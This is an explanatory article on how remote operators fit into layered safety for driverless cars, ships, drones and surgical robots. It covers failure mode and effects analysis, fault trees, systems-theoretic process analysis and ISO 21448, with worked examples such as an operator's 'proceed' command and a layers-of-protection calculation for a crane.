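# What remote operators must understand about the whole system: layered safety in AI-assisted remote operation

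## Remote operation and the operator's part in its safety

In remote operation, a person called the remote operator controls, assists or supervises a machine from another location. Companies and public bodies use it for cars, ships, drones, surgical robots and industrial plant, and software increasingly does part of the operator's work. The operator may steer the machine directly or may only respond when the software cannot resolve a situation.

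A driverless car at a congested pick-up zone is a typical case of remote operation. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other developers of driverless vehicles described their remote operations in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about them. Motional, one of the seven, wrote that when its car meets unusual traffic controls, it stops and sends a control room in Las Vegas a request, a view of the scene and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects nothing in the way.

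### The control loop

Information in such a system travels in a loop. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners measure the scene. The automation (the software that senses, decides and acts on the machine) locates the car, identifies the objects around it, predicts where they will be a few seconds later, and plans a path and speed. A data link carries the sensor data to the control room, where a display shows it to the operator. The operator decides what to do and enters a command, the link carries the command back, and the actuators (steering, throttle and brakes) move the car. The scene has now changed, and the sensors measure it again.

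Several of these steps change the data or commands that pass through them. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vehicle must compress its sensor data before sending it, and that software in the control room may modify the data again before a screen shows it. Commands change on the way back too. For example, an operator may click a few points on a map, which software joins into a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a display with live camera pictures, which the operator can rewind, beside a three-dimensional drawing of what the car perceives. An object that the software missed will be absent from the drawing even if the camera picture shows it. The link also adds latency, or delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives Motional's figures as 300 milliseconds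 from car to operator and 80 milliseconds back.

### Driving, assistance, intervention and monitoring

Engineers have not agreed on names for what the operator does. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found that standards bodies and companies used the same terms inconsistently, and split the job into assistance and control according to how much control the person has. Shi and colleagues instead classify the job by the stage of the vehicle's own processing (sense, plan or act) that uses the person's input. If the vehicle uses the input only at the sense or plan stage, the person is giving remote assistance and the automation still carries out the movement. If the input goes to the controllers or actuators at the act stage, the person is doing remote driving.

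An operator's equipment does not determine whether they are driving the car or assisting it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped before a dark patch on the road because it cannot tell whether the patch is a shadow or an obstacle. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals steers straight over the patch on the screen. If the car uses this input only as information that the patch is harmless, and then plans and drives its own path, the operator has given assistance.

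Remote driving is rare among American robotaxi companies. Tesla told Markey that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, once the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and that the vehicle then limits them to 10 miles per hour. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that the news site Electrek counted five collisions after such takeovers. In one, in Austin in July 2025, the operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. Tesla does not disclose how often operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an operator prompt a stranded car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Waymo's description does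 not specify at which stage the car takes in the prompt, so the test of Shi and colleagues cannot classify the tool.

Some commands don't fit neatly into either category. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) use the term "remote intervention" when the operator overrides the automation without driving, by ordering a safe stop, switching the automation off, releasing the car to continue, or sounding the horn. Shi and colleagues describe this category but leave it out of their own scheme, which counts switching off a defective vehicle as assistance.

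Remote monitoring means watching the machine's condition and surroundings. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of driving or assisting because, they argue, people monitor well only when they know what they are looking for. They require it when an assistant sends the vehicle somewhere the automation would not have gone by itself. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving-car safety for about 30 years, divides the roles differently. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* separates a supervisor, who must notice trouble and step in unprompted, from a decider, who answers when the machine sends a request. The distinction matters for safety because it determines who must detect the problem.

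The same range of work appears in other fields:

- At sea, a crew ashore may run a ship from a remote operations centre. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a safety code for such ships in May 2026; under it, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) notes that few commercial ships yet sail without crews or under remote control.
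- A drone pilot who places waypoints on a map and lets the autopilot fly between them contributes at the plan stage, much like a remote assistant.
- In robotic surgery the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments follow the surgeon's hands. This is direct remote control, the counterpart of remote driving, often from only a few metres away.

### Design limits, fallback states and safety layers

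Engineers design automation for particular conditions, such as certain types of road, weather, light and traffic, which make up its operational design domain. Remote driving has such a domain too. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, observe that automation struggles most with temporary changes such as roadworks and with unpredictable road users, while remote driving depends on network coverage, which can split its usable area into separate patches. They argue for combining the two. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the paper somewhat overstates the case against remote assistance. It describes the vehicle as stopping before an assistant can help, whereas Waymo's cars keep making their own driving decisions while a request is open.

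A fallback state is a predefined condition, such as stopped at the kerb, that the machine enters when it cannot continue safely. In road rules it is called a minimal risk condition. Wolf and colleagues assume in their framework that the vehicle always reaches a suitable one safely. But a car that has stopped safely can still block an ambulance. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Tesla justifies its limited remote driving partly on the ground that an operator can move a badly placed car before anyone reaches it on foot. Other machines have fewer good places to stop. A fixed-wing drone must keep flying until it lands, and a surgical robot may freeze with its instruments inside the patient.

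A safety layer is a safeguard meant to prevent harm even if other safeguards fail. Nuro, another of the seven companies, described its approach as several independent layers. On a robotaxi, these might include automatic collision avoidance, the automation's refusal of unsafe advice, a stop when the connection drops, and the operator's own judgement. The value of the human layer depends heavily on whether the layers are independent. Shi and colleagues describe how that independence can be lost. If an operator mistakenly tells the vehicle that an area is clear and the automation therefore disregards an object it had already detected there, the mistake has disabled the check that should have caught it.

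### What learned automation changes

Much of traditional safety engineering deals with broken parts, such as a failed sensor or a stuck valve, which a careful engineer can list. Software trained on examples to recognise objects or plan movements can also make mistakes while every part works as specified, because the scene differs from what it learned. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions under manual traffic control, and the remedy was a software update. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes one incident behind the company's troubles on freeways. California police were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to hold traffic back, and a Waymo car tried to get past.

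The other change is that in many of these systems the automation determines when a person becomes involved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its operators do not watch vehicles continuously but respond to requests from the car. The company's letter to Markey adds that a car may send a request even when it could proceed confidently, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an operator answers. This spares people long hours of watching uneventful video, but it also means that the operator protects against only those errors that the automation flags. If the software misreads a roadblock and does not flag any uncertainty, it sends no request, and a person who would have recognised the patrol cars at a glance never sees them.

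### System-level understanding

An operator in this position needs more than good eyesight and a knowledge of traffic law. System-level understanding is knowing how the machine, its safeguards, the link, the interface and the other people involved interact, including what each assumes about the others. An operator who has it can answer five questions at any moment:

1. *What state is the machine in?* A stationary car may be waiting for an answer, holding a fallback state or parked with its automation off. The picture on the screen can look the same in each case, while the right command differs.
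2. *Who has authority now?* Tesla's automation must grant an operator direct access, and Aurora's trucks never accept remote driving. Even a remote driver may not have the last word: in the shared-control designs that Hans and Walter describe, automatic emergency braking can override the driver's commands. A police officer in the road may have authority over all of them.
3. *What will each safeguard do?* Motional's car will not carry out a plan if it detects an object in the path, whatever the operator suggests. An operator cannot count on similar protection after misreporting the colour of a traffic light, if the car sent the question because its own reading was uncertain.
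4. *What can I not see?* Koopman gives the case of a person trapped under a vehicle that has poor sensing beneath it. Delay hides things too, since the operator always sees a scene slightly in the past.
5. *What happens if I do nothing?* If no operator replies, an Aurora truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car may resolve its own question and drive on. A remote driver who does nothing leaves a moving vehicle without a driver unless a safeguard stops it.

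An operator can know how to use the console without understanding the whole system. For example, they can learn which button releases a stopped car without learning which checks the car will make before it moves. Tesla and Waymo describe their training differently. In its letter, Tesla mentions vehicle readings and the appropriate commands for various scenarios. In its own letter, Waymo mentions lectures on the concepts and capabilities of the automation, followed by simulations built from recorded events. These summaries are too brief to establish which company's operators understand more.

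Operating a system remotely takes different knowledge from building its software. An engineer may be able to explain how a perception network was trained without knowing that the control-room picture is a third of a second old. The operator doesn't need to know the network's architecture, but does need to know the kinds of scene it tends to misread. Shi and colleagues leave open which skills and training remote operators need, and whether assistants and drivers need different ones.

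### Whether safety should depend on the operator's knowledge

The developers' letters argue that a vehicle's safety should not depend on its remote operator. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe if an operator fails to respond for any reason. Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, even if the operator had worked from outdated images. If these designs perform as described, an operator's misunderstanding delays the vehicle and perhaps blocks a lane, but does not cause a crash. Streetsblog USA starts from a more critical position but reaches a similar design principle, calling for tested default actions and for remote helpers with defined powers that the company can quickly withdraw.

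Koopman rejects the claim that people who answer an automated vehicle's requests for help have no responsibility for safety. He argues that automation confident enough to act would not need to send a request, so the answer changes what the vehicle does, and a wrong answer can cause an accident. The argument is strong, but an answer can change the vehicle's behaviour without changing its safety if it only settles whether a stopped car continues its trip or stays where it is. In at least one case, the answer did affect safety. Markey's office cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo vehicle, relying on incorrect information from a remote operator, passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. The automation could have rejected the operator's advice.

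Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the vehicle and the remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. He writes elsewhere that some systems make human mistakes inevitable and that blaming people for those mistakes is unjust. He does not conclude that better-informed operators can make every design safe. Safety therefore depends heavily on how often a machine can neither check the operator's answer nor wait safely without one. Markey asked all seven companies how often their operators step in, and they all declined to say.

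## Listing the ways a remotely operated system can fail

Even without figures on how often operators step in, engineers can use hazard analysis to work out in advance which situations would make safety depend on the operator. Hazard analysis is the systematic listing of ways a system could cause harm, and three methods are common. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the system's parts and trace each failure to its consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to its causes. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the commands that people and software give and look for circumstances in which each command would be dangerous.

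### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table with one row for each failure mode, which is a specific way in which a component or function can fail. The team builds it in six steps:

1. List what each part of the system is supposed to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could fail: it stops, works only partly or intermittently, gives a wrong output, or gives the right output late.
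3. Trace the effects of each failure on the machine and on people.
4. List the possible causes.
5. Record how anyone would detect the failure, and which safeguards would limit the harm.
6. Score the row and decide what to change.

Here is a row for the video feed of a driverless car whose remote operator answers its requests for help. The entries and scores are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
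| Function | Show the operator the road ahead, with a picture less than half a second old |
| Failure mode | The screen keeps showing the last picture it received |
| Effect | The operator judges an old scene and may send the car towards a person who has since stepped into the road |
| Causes | The video encoder crashes, the network stops delivering data, or the display software hangs |
| Detection | Nothing automatic; the operator may notice that nothing moves, but a quiet street looks the same |
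| Safeguard | The car's own collision avoidance |
| Scores | Severity 9, occurrence 2, detection 7 |

Each score runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which here is 9 × 2 × 7 = 126. Suppose the team adds a check that blanks the screen when the picture is more than half a second old. A blank screen is safer than a frozen one because the operator knows something is wrong. The detection score might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 36. The check must run at the control-room end, on what the screen shows, because a check in the car would miss a hang in the display software.

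Teams use the risk priority number to decide what to fix first, but it can mislead them. Its component scores are ordinal: they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no definite meaning. For example, a parking sensor that overestimates distances, causing the car to scrape a bollard, might have severity 4, occurrence 5 and detection 7. It would score 140 and rank above the frozen video.

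As rough values, suppose severity 9 means a death, valued at $10 million, and severity 4 means a $1,000 repair, while occurrence 2 means once in 100,000 hours and occurrence 5 means once in 1,000 hours. If both failures are equally likely to cause harm when they occur, the expected cost of the frozen video is 100 times that of the faulty sensor, yet the sensor ranks higher. A team can avoid the worst of these errors by sorting on severity first and using the other two scores only to order rows of similar severity.

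Broken parts deserve this attention. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) reviewed more than 10,000 adverse events with surgical robots reported to the US regulator between 2000 and 2013, and found that 88% involved malfunctions of the device or its instruments. The true share may be lower, because a database of device problems tends to collect malfunctions. But each row in an FMEA starts with a failure, usually a single one, and accidents can also come from a combination of parts that each work as designed.

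### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, the analyst writes an accident at the top of a diagram and lists the events that could cause it below. An OR gate connects events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate connects events that must all happen together.

Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) drew a fault tree for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ships). They imagined three identical unmanned ships, with one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore. The tree's top event is a ship failing to avoid a collision. Four of its five branches follow the steps of avoiding one: detecting an object, analysing the situation, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. The fifth covers the loss of supervision from the shore, for example because the electronic chart freezes or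 the operator falls ill.

In the detection branch, both the ship's system and the operator miss an object. The operator may not realise that the system has missed anything, or may realise it but still be unable to make out the object in fog or snow. The operator is meant to give the ship a second chance to detect the object, but if the software does not register that it has missed something, it raises no alarm, and an operator dividing their attention among three ships has little reason to look. A wrong classification can also go unnoticed. If the software mistakes a fishing vessel for a cargo ship on passage, it raises no alarm, whereas an object it cannot classify at all can trigger one.

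Øie and colleagues left probabilities out of their tree because they had no valid data and did not think expert judgement would be reliable. The diagram therefore shows the routes to a collision, but not how likely each one is or how often the ship and the operator would fail together.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for systems in which software and people interact so closely that an accident can happen without any part failing. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents arise when someone or something gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2021) set out the method in four steps in *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles*.

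The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards, which are system states that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The analyst then diagrams the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what information comes back. Every controller in the diagram has a model of what it controls. Software stores its model as data, while the operator's model is what the operator believes about the machine's states, what changes them, and what each command will do.

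In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by testing each command against four guide phrases. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* lists them: not providing the command causes a hazard; providing it causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; it stops too soon or lasts too long. Each entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe, because braking, for example, is dangerous in some situations and essential in others. Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect.

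### A worked example: "proceed"

A driverless car might stop in its lane and request help. The operator can answer "proceed", and the automation then plans the path and drives it.

The losses are injury to a person, damage to property, and delay to an emergency service. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: the car moves too close to a person or object.
- H2: the car moves against a signal or an official's instruction.
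- H3: the car stands where it blocks or endangers others.

In the control structure, the operator's command passes through the console and the data link to the automation, which controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The car sends back camera pictures, a drawing of the objects it has detected, its current mode and the text of its request. A police officer at the scene can also direct the car, but may have no way to speak to the operator.

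| Type of unsafe control action | Example for "proceed" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator does not send it while the car blocks a fire engine and the road ahead is clear | H3 |
| Provided | The operator sends it while a person is in the car's path | H1 |
| Provided | The operator sends it while a police officer is holding traffic | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator sends it before a cyclist has finished crossing, or it reaches the car after a gap in traffic has closed | H1 |
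| Stopped too soon | The permission expires when the car is halfway across a junction | H3 |
| Lasts too long | The permission remains valid after the scene has changed | H1 |

The permission an operator gives by clicking "Proceed" lasts beyond the click itself, and the last two rows of the table show why the designers must decide how long it should last.

One entry, in which the operator sends "proceed" while a person is in the car's path, could have several causes. The video feed may have frozen, as in the FMEA. The camera may be working perfectly but have no view of the ground just in front of the bumper. The operator may also have misunderstood the request, taking "Can I pass?" to refer to a parked van when the car had stopped for the person beside it.

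The same analysis can identify an accident in which no component has failed. Suppose the car stops for an empty cardboard box. Its designers have specified that after a "proceed" command, the automation ignores anything it detects in a patch of road around the object for ten seconds, since otherwise the box would stop the car again. The operator sees a box on an empty street and sends "proceed" after four seconds. The link delivers the command within its normal delay. As the car starts to move, a child runs out from between two parked cars to fetch the box, and the car drives towards the child.

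The camera, link, software and brakes all worked to specification, and the operator's answer was right for the picture on the screen. The accident happened because the operator and the designers had made conflicting assumptions. The operator believed the car would still stop for anything new, as it did after every other kind of answer. The designers had expected the operator to watch the patch and cancel the permission if anyone entered it. An FMEA of this car could contain a correct row for every part and still omit the danger to the child. An analyst using STPA can find it by asking what the operator would have to believe for the command to seem safe.

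The analyst then turns the scenario into a design constraint. Here, the permission should cover only the object in the picture that the operator saw, and any new detection should cancel that permission.

### What published analyses have found

Hoffmann and Diermeyer applied STPA to remote driving over a mobile network. They found 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone. They traced one of these, failing to brake for an object ahead, to 27 causal factors. In some, the operator has a wrong model of the objects around the car, of the car's size and motion, or of how the car and the interface behave. In others, the network drops data or delivers it in the wrong order, the display skips frames, or the interface has wrong settings for the camera's position and draws the object outside the car's predicted path. Three concern missing or wrong training. Delay is not among the 27. The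 analysts identified it when they considered braking too late, which suggests that working through all four types of unsafe action brings out different causes.

A similar analysis of a remotely controlled ship is less useful to a designer. In *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025) attribute operators' unsafe commands to late information, misread data and confusing interfaces. Their countermeasures include asking the operator to confirm critical commands and rejecting values outside a safe range. But many of their entries give the cause of a wrong command without the situation that makes it dangerous. They also acknowledge that relying on secondary data limits the accuracy of their results.

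Alemzadeh and colleagues listed failure scenarios for robotic surgery and then tested them on RAVEN II, an open-source research robot whose arms follow a surgeon's commands over a network. They used STPA to choose where to introduce faults, then corrupted values in the control software 2,146 times, across 45 scenarios, while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most of the faults had no visible effect or stopped the robot before it could log the result. Others made the arms jump so sharply that cables broke.

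In one scenario, corrupted messages indicated to the software that the hardware was in emergency stop when it was not. The software then entered emergency stop itself and ceased sending the regular signal that kept the hardware running, which caused the hardware to stop. The analysis also found that nothing monitored the start-up movement or the internal data connection, and that no hardware check caught unsafe motor commands. The safety controller received no feedback from the motors and brakes, although the robot's original specification had called for it. These results are from 2015 and concern one research robot, but they illustrate how an analysis can reveal that a specified safeguard is missing from the actual system.

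*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot stand beside the patient during the exposure because of the radiation, so the radiographer adjusts the arms by remote control. The researchers divided the procedure into eight stages and identified 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, and seven errors that could occur at any stage. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it is steady, or trigger the X-ray before checking the posture.

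The researchers concluded that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread states rather than component failures. This result is less surprising because they had applied STPA only to people's actions. However, timing problems were also prominent in their separate analysis of technical and procedural deviations. They tightened all 19 original safety and performance requirements and added eight. One new requirement is to keep the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. The findings and requirements are based on a model of the procedure, since no clinic uses the robot yet.

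A careful analysis can also leave out the operator. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, examined an automated car that a person could also control remotely. They found 14 unsafe control actions for one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian. They set aside the two that involved human error during remote control, which they said needed a separate analysis, and derived 103 loss scenarios from the other 12. They acknowledge that remote control is an important source of dangerous behaviour, but an engineer who treated the 103 scenarios as the complete list for this car would miss operator errors.

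There is little evidence on whether FMEA or STPA finds more faults. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both to the same forward collision avoidance system and concluded that they gave similar results. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for control systems in nuclear plants, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods had missed. These findings are compatible, because a collision avoidance system has a fairly narrow job and the case for STPA is strongest where people and software share control. Counting entries would not settle which method finds more, because an analyst can split one scenario into five by adding detail.

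### From the list to what the operator must know

Many entries in these lists end with a safeguard such as "the operator will notice" or "the operator will stop the vehicle". Operators can do this only if the designers give them a display that makes the problem visible, enough time to act, and training in what to look for and what to do. The table applies these requirements to cases from the analyses above.

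| Safeguard in the list | Display | Time limit | Training item |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator will notice that the video has frozen | The age of the picture | Before the operator sends the next command | How a frozen picture of a quiet street looks, and which other cameras to check |
| The operator will cancel "proceed" if someone enters the cleared patch | The outline of the patch and the seconds remaining | Before the car needs to start braking | Which of the car's checks "proceed" suspends |
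| The operator will correct a ship that has misidentified another vessel | The ship's classification beside the camera picture | Before the last manoeuvre that would avoid a collision | Which types of vessel the software confuses |

The time limit is often the easiest of the three to check. Suppose a car is moving at 2 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 metres ahead, and needs 1 metre to stop. It must start braking within 9 metres, or 4.5 seconds. Motional's link delays would take up about 0.4 seconds of that, leaving the operator 4.1 seconds to notice the obstacle, understand it and press the button. If operators in trials typically need six seconds, the team should delete this safeguard from the list.

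Øie and colleagues derived measures of all these kinds from their fault tree. They call for the system to sort alarms by priority, so that operators don't miss an important one among many others, and for screens that let an operator supervise the whole fleet while working on one ship. They also recommend training in what the automation can and cannot do, including when to take manual control. They note a limit to what displays can achieve, because an operator ashore relies largely on the same sensor data as the ship's software. The operator can correct the software only if the screen shows that data in a form that a person can interpret better than the software can.

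Sometimes it is better to remove a responsibility from the operator. In the mammography study, the X-ray lock means that the radiographer no longer has to remember to wait until the patient is still. Stefanakos and colleagues chose such locks to reduce reliance on people timing their actions correctly. However, training must then cover the lock, so that the radiographer knows why the button does nothing. They also added a requirement that the system indicate when an automated decision is still provisional or awaiting confirmation.

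### Why nobody can show that a list is complete

STPA gives the analyst a systematic way to go through commands, but not to find every cause. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) analysed vehicles that coordinate by radio and found 98 unsafe control actions. They report that the steps up to that point were well structured, but that they searched for causes by brainstorming until nobody could think of any more. Graubohm and colleagues defend the method as more than brainstorming, since each search starts from a specific dangerous action and does not rely only on one person's ideas. But they also found that the analyst has to supply the hazards and the dangerous vehicle movements at the start, and if one is missing, the analysis also misses everything that would have followed from it. They conclude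 that checking the thoroughness of an STPA remains an open problem.

Even a list of known conditions grows quickly when combinations are included. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists 105 scenarios relevant to remote intervention, collected from interviews with 13 safety experts at one exhibition centre in Birmingham, England. Scenarios can also occur together, and 105 of them make 5,460 possible pairs and 187,460 groups of three, though many of those would be impossible or harmless.

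Hoffmann and Diermeyer kept their analysis manageable by describing each driving context with only five variables. The car is moving or stopped, the nearest traffic is in one of four positions (counting "none"), the surface has high or low grip, signs or signals are present or absent, and the lane's curvature is changing or constant. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 contexts. Testing one command in each context against four types of unsafe action takes 256 questions, and the scheme still has no separate variable for darkness, roadworks or a police officer.

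Combinations of conditions matter most when one condition removes the safeguard against another. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automation cannot be relied on to reach a suitable fallback state because it is in conditions it was not designed for. The operator could deal with the roadworks if the connection held, and the automation could deal with a lost connection inside its design domain, but when the two problems coincide the car can rely on neither. Wolf and colleagues' framework for control centres assumes that this case does not occur.

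Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle could still bring it to an adequate fallback state. Simply braking in a straight line may not qualify, since in their group's earlier simulations this could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle following. The proposal is attractive because the same fallback covers many combinations of failures, so analysts need only examine one system thoroughly instead of listing every way the connection could be lost. But that system must itself work among the cones and workers that the main automation could not handle, and the paper demonstrates the idea only on an example.

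Learned components add a different difficulty, because nobody can list every scene that an object-recognition network will misread. It is easy to enter "fails to recognise a person" in an FMEA, but the listed causes would have to cover unusual clothing, postures, lighting, backgrounds and combinations of these, most of which nobody has thought of. A team could have listed the rolling roadblock that confused a Waymo car, since it was an ordinary police procedure, but only if someone had remembered it.

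### ISO 21448 and the search for unknown conditions

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken. Graubohm and colleagues explain its main terms. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle. A triggering condition is the part of a scenario that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, here the low sun. Foreseeable misuse also counts as a triggering condition, so the standard can cover a remote operator's predictable mistakes.

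The standard calls for developers to search for triggering conditions systematically, and lists STPA as one possible method. Developers can start from a known weakness and ask which scenes would expose it, or start from road conditions and ask how each would affect the vehicle. They also test the vehicle to find dangerous scenarios that nobody predicted, and add those to the known ones. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, which is more realistic than proving that the list is complete.

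Graubohm and colleagues tried the search on their automated car. They found that 55 of their 103 scenarios could involve a triggering condition, and linked these to 18 conditions, such as rain and a dirty vehicle. They removed the other 48 because those involved faults, such as broken control units or communication networks, which a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers. Dividing the work this way is sensible for a single cause but awkward when causes combine. The car in the roadworks has both an unfamiliar scene and a degraded link, and two teams working from separate lists could each assume that the other had covered the combination.

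Graubohm and colleagues point out that the standard's main approach, reasoning from causes to their effects on the vehicle, starts from triggering conditions the team already knows. It therefore does little to find new ones. Working backwards from dangerous behaviour can find more, but only for the behaviours the team thought to write down.

Developers have to find the rest by testing, which is slow when the dangerous conditions are rare and varied. Suppose 1,000 different triggering conditions each occur at random about once in a million kilometres. A test of a million kilometres has a 37% chance of missing any particular one, so about 370 would remain undiscovered, and the system would encounter one of them about every 2,700 kilometres. Tripling the test distance would leave about 50, or one encounter every 20,000 kilometres. A software update can also change which scenes the automation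 misreads, and developers then have to repeat part of the search.

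## Combining layers of protection and counting the human as one

Developers cannot find every dangerous condition in advance, so they give a machine several safety layers. Engineers call this defence in depth, an approach best known from nuclear power. A reactor has automatic systems that act when pressure or temperature crosses a threshold, equipment that cools it, and a strong enclosure to contain any release of radioactive material. When a remote operator is one of the layers, the protection they add depends on how often they fail when needed and whether they tend to fail on the same occasions as the other layers.

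### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

The most familiar picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. It shows defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes for their weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added holes. Rob Lee later suggested the cheese slices, and Reason published that version in a medical journal in 2000.

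Reason distinguished two sources of holes. An active failure is an error by someone at the controls, such as a remote operator sending "proceed" while a person is in the way. A latent condition is a weakness that may go unnoticed for years, such as poor training or a maintenance schedule that leaves camera lenses dirty.

Leveson, the developer of STPA, criticizes the model for assuming that the barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. Real layers often fail from a shared cause. For example, one dirty lens can hide an obstacle from both the automation and the operator. One layer can also weaken another, as in the earlier case of an operator's mistaken "all clear".

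In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends Reason's model. He agrees that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he does not count this as a fault in the model. He argues that major accidents usually happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, rather than through an extremely improbable coincidence. Larouzee and Le Coze also defend Reason, pointing out that his earlier diagrams traced failures back to managers' decisions about training, maintenance and resources. A single decision to cut maintenance could weaken several defences, so Reason's theory allows for shared causes even though the popular drawing does not show them.

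People also understand less from the drawing than its popularity suggests. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable using the model. Only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes, and few thought of adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer. An engineer who wants to know whether three layers are enough also needs a calculation.

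### Multiplying the layers

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, use layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst starts with an initiating event, which is something that will cause an accident if no safeguard works, and estimates how often it happens. Each layer then gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The calculation is:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × the product of each layer's probability of failure on demand

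Suppose software drives an overhead crane in a factory, and about once a year it sends the crane too far, towards a platform where people work. Three layers protect them:

- An automatic stop, which uses a camera to measure the crane's position, fails 1 time in 100.
- A remote operator, who watches the crane on a screen and can halt it, fails 1 time in 10.
- A mechanical limit, which cuts the power when the crane pushes against it, fails 1 time in 100.

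The accident frequency is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Without the operator it would be 0.0001, so the operator appears to make the crane ten times safer.

Published examples have the same form. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper on alarms by the safety consultancy exida, starts with an event that happens once every two years and multiplies its frequency by 0.07, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.3 to get 0.000021 fires a year. These factors include the chance of ignition and the chances that safeguards fail, among them a pressure relief valve and an operator's response to an alarm. The multiplication is valid only if each factor is the chance of failure given that everything before it has already gone wrong. Analysts usually have figures for each layer on its own, which equal these conditional chances only when the layers are independent.

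### When layers share a cause

A common cause is one fault or condition that defeats several layers at once. For similar components, engineers often represent it with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that would also disable its twin. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For example, suppose the crane has two identical cameras, and each fails to show the crane's position correctly 1 time in 100. If they failed independently, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. If β is 0.1, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 time in 925. A third identical camera would hardly help if the same fog or faulty software update affected all three, because it would reduce only the second, smaller term. A different kind of sensor could help more by lowering β.

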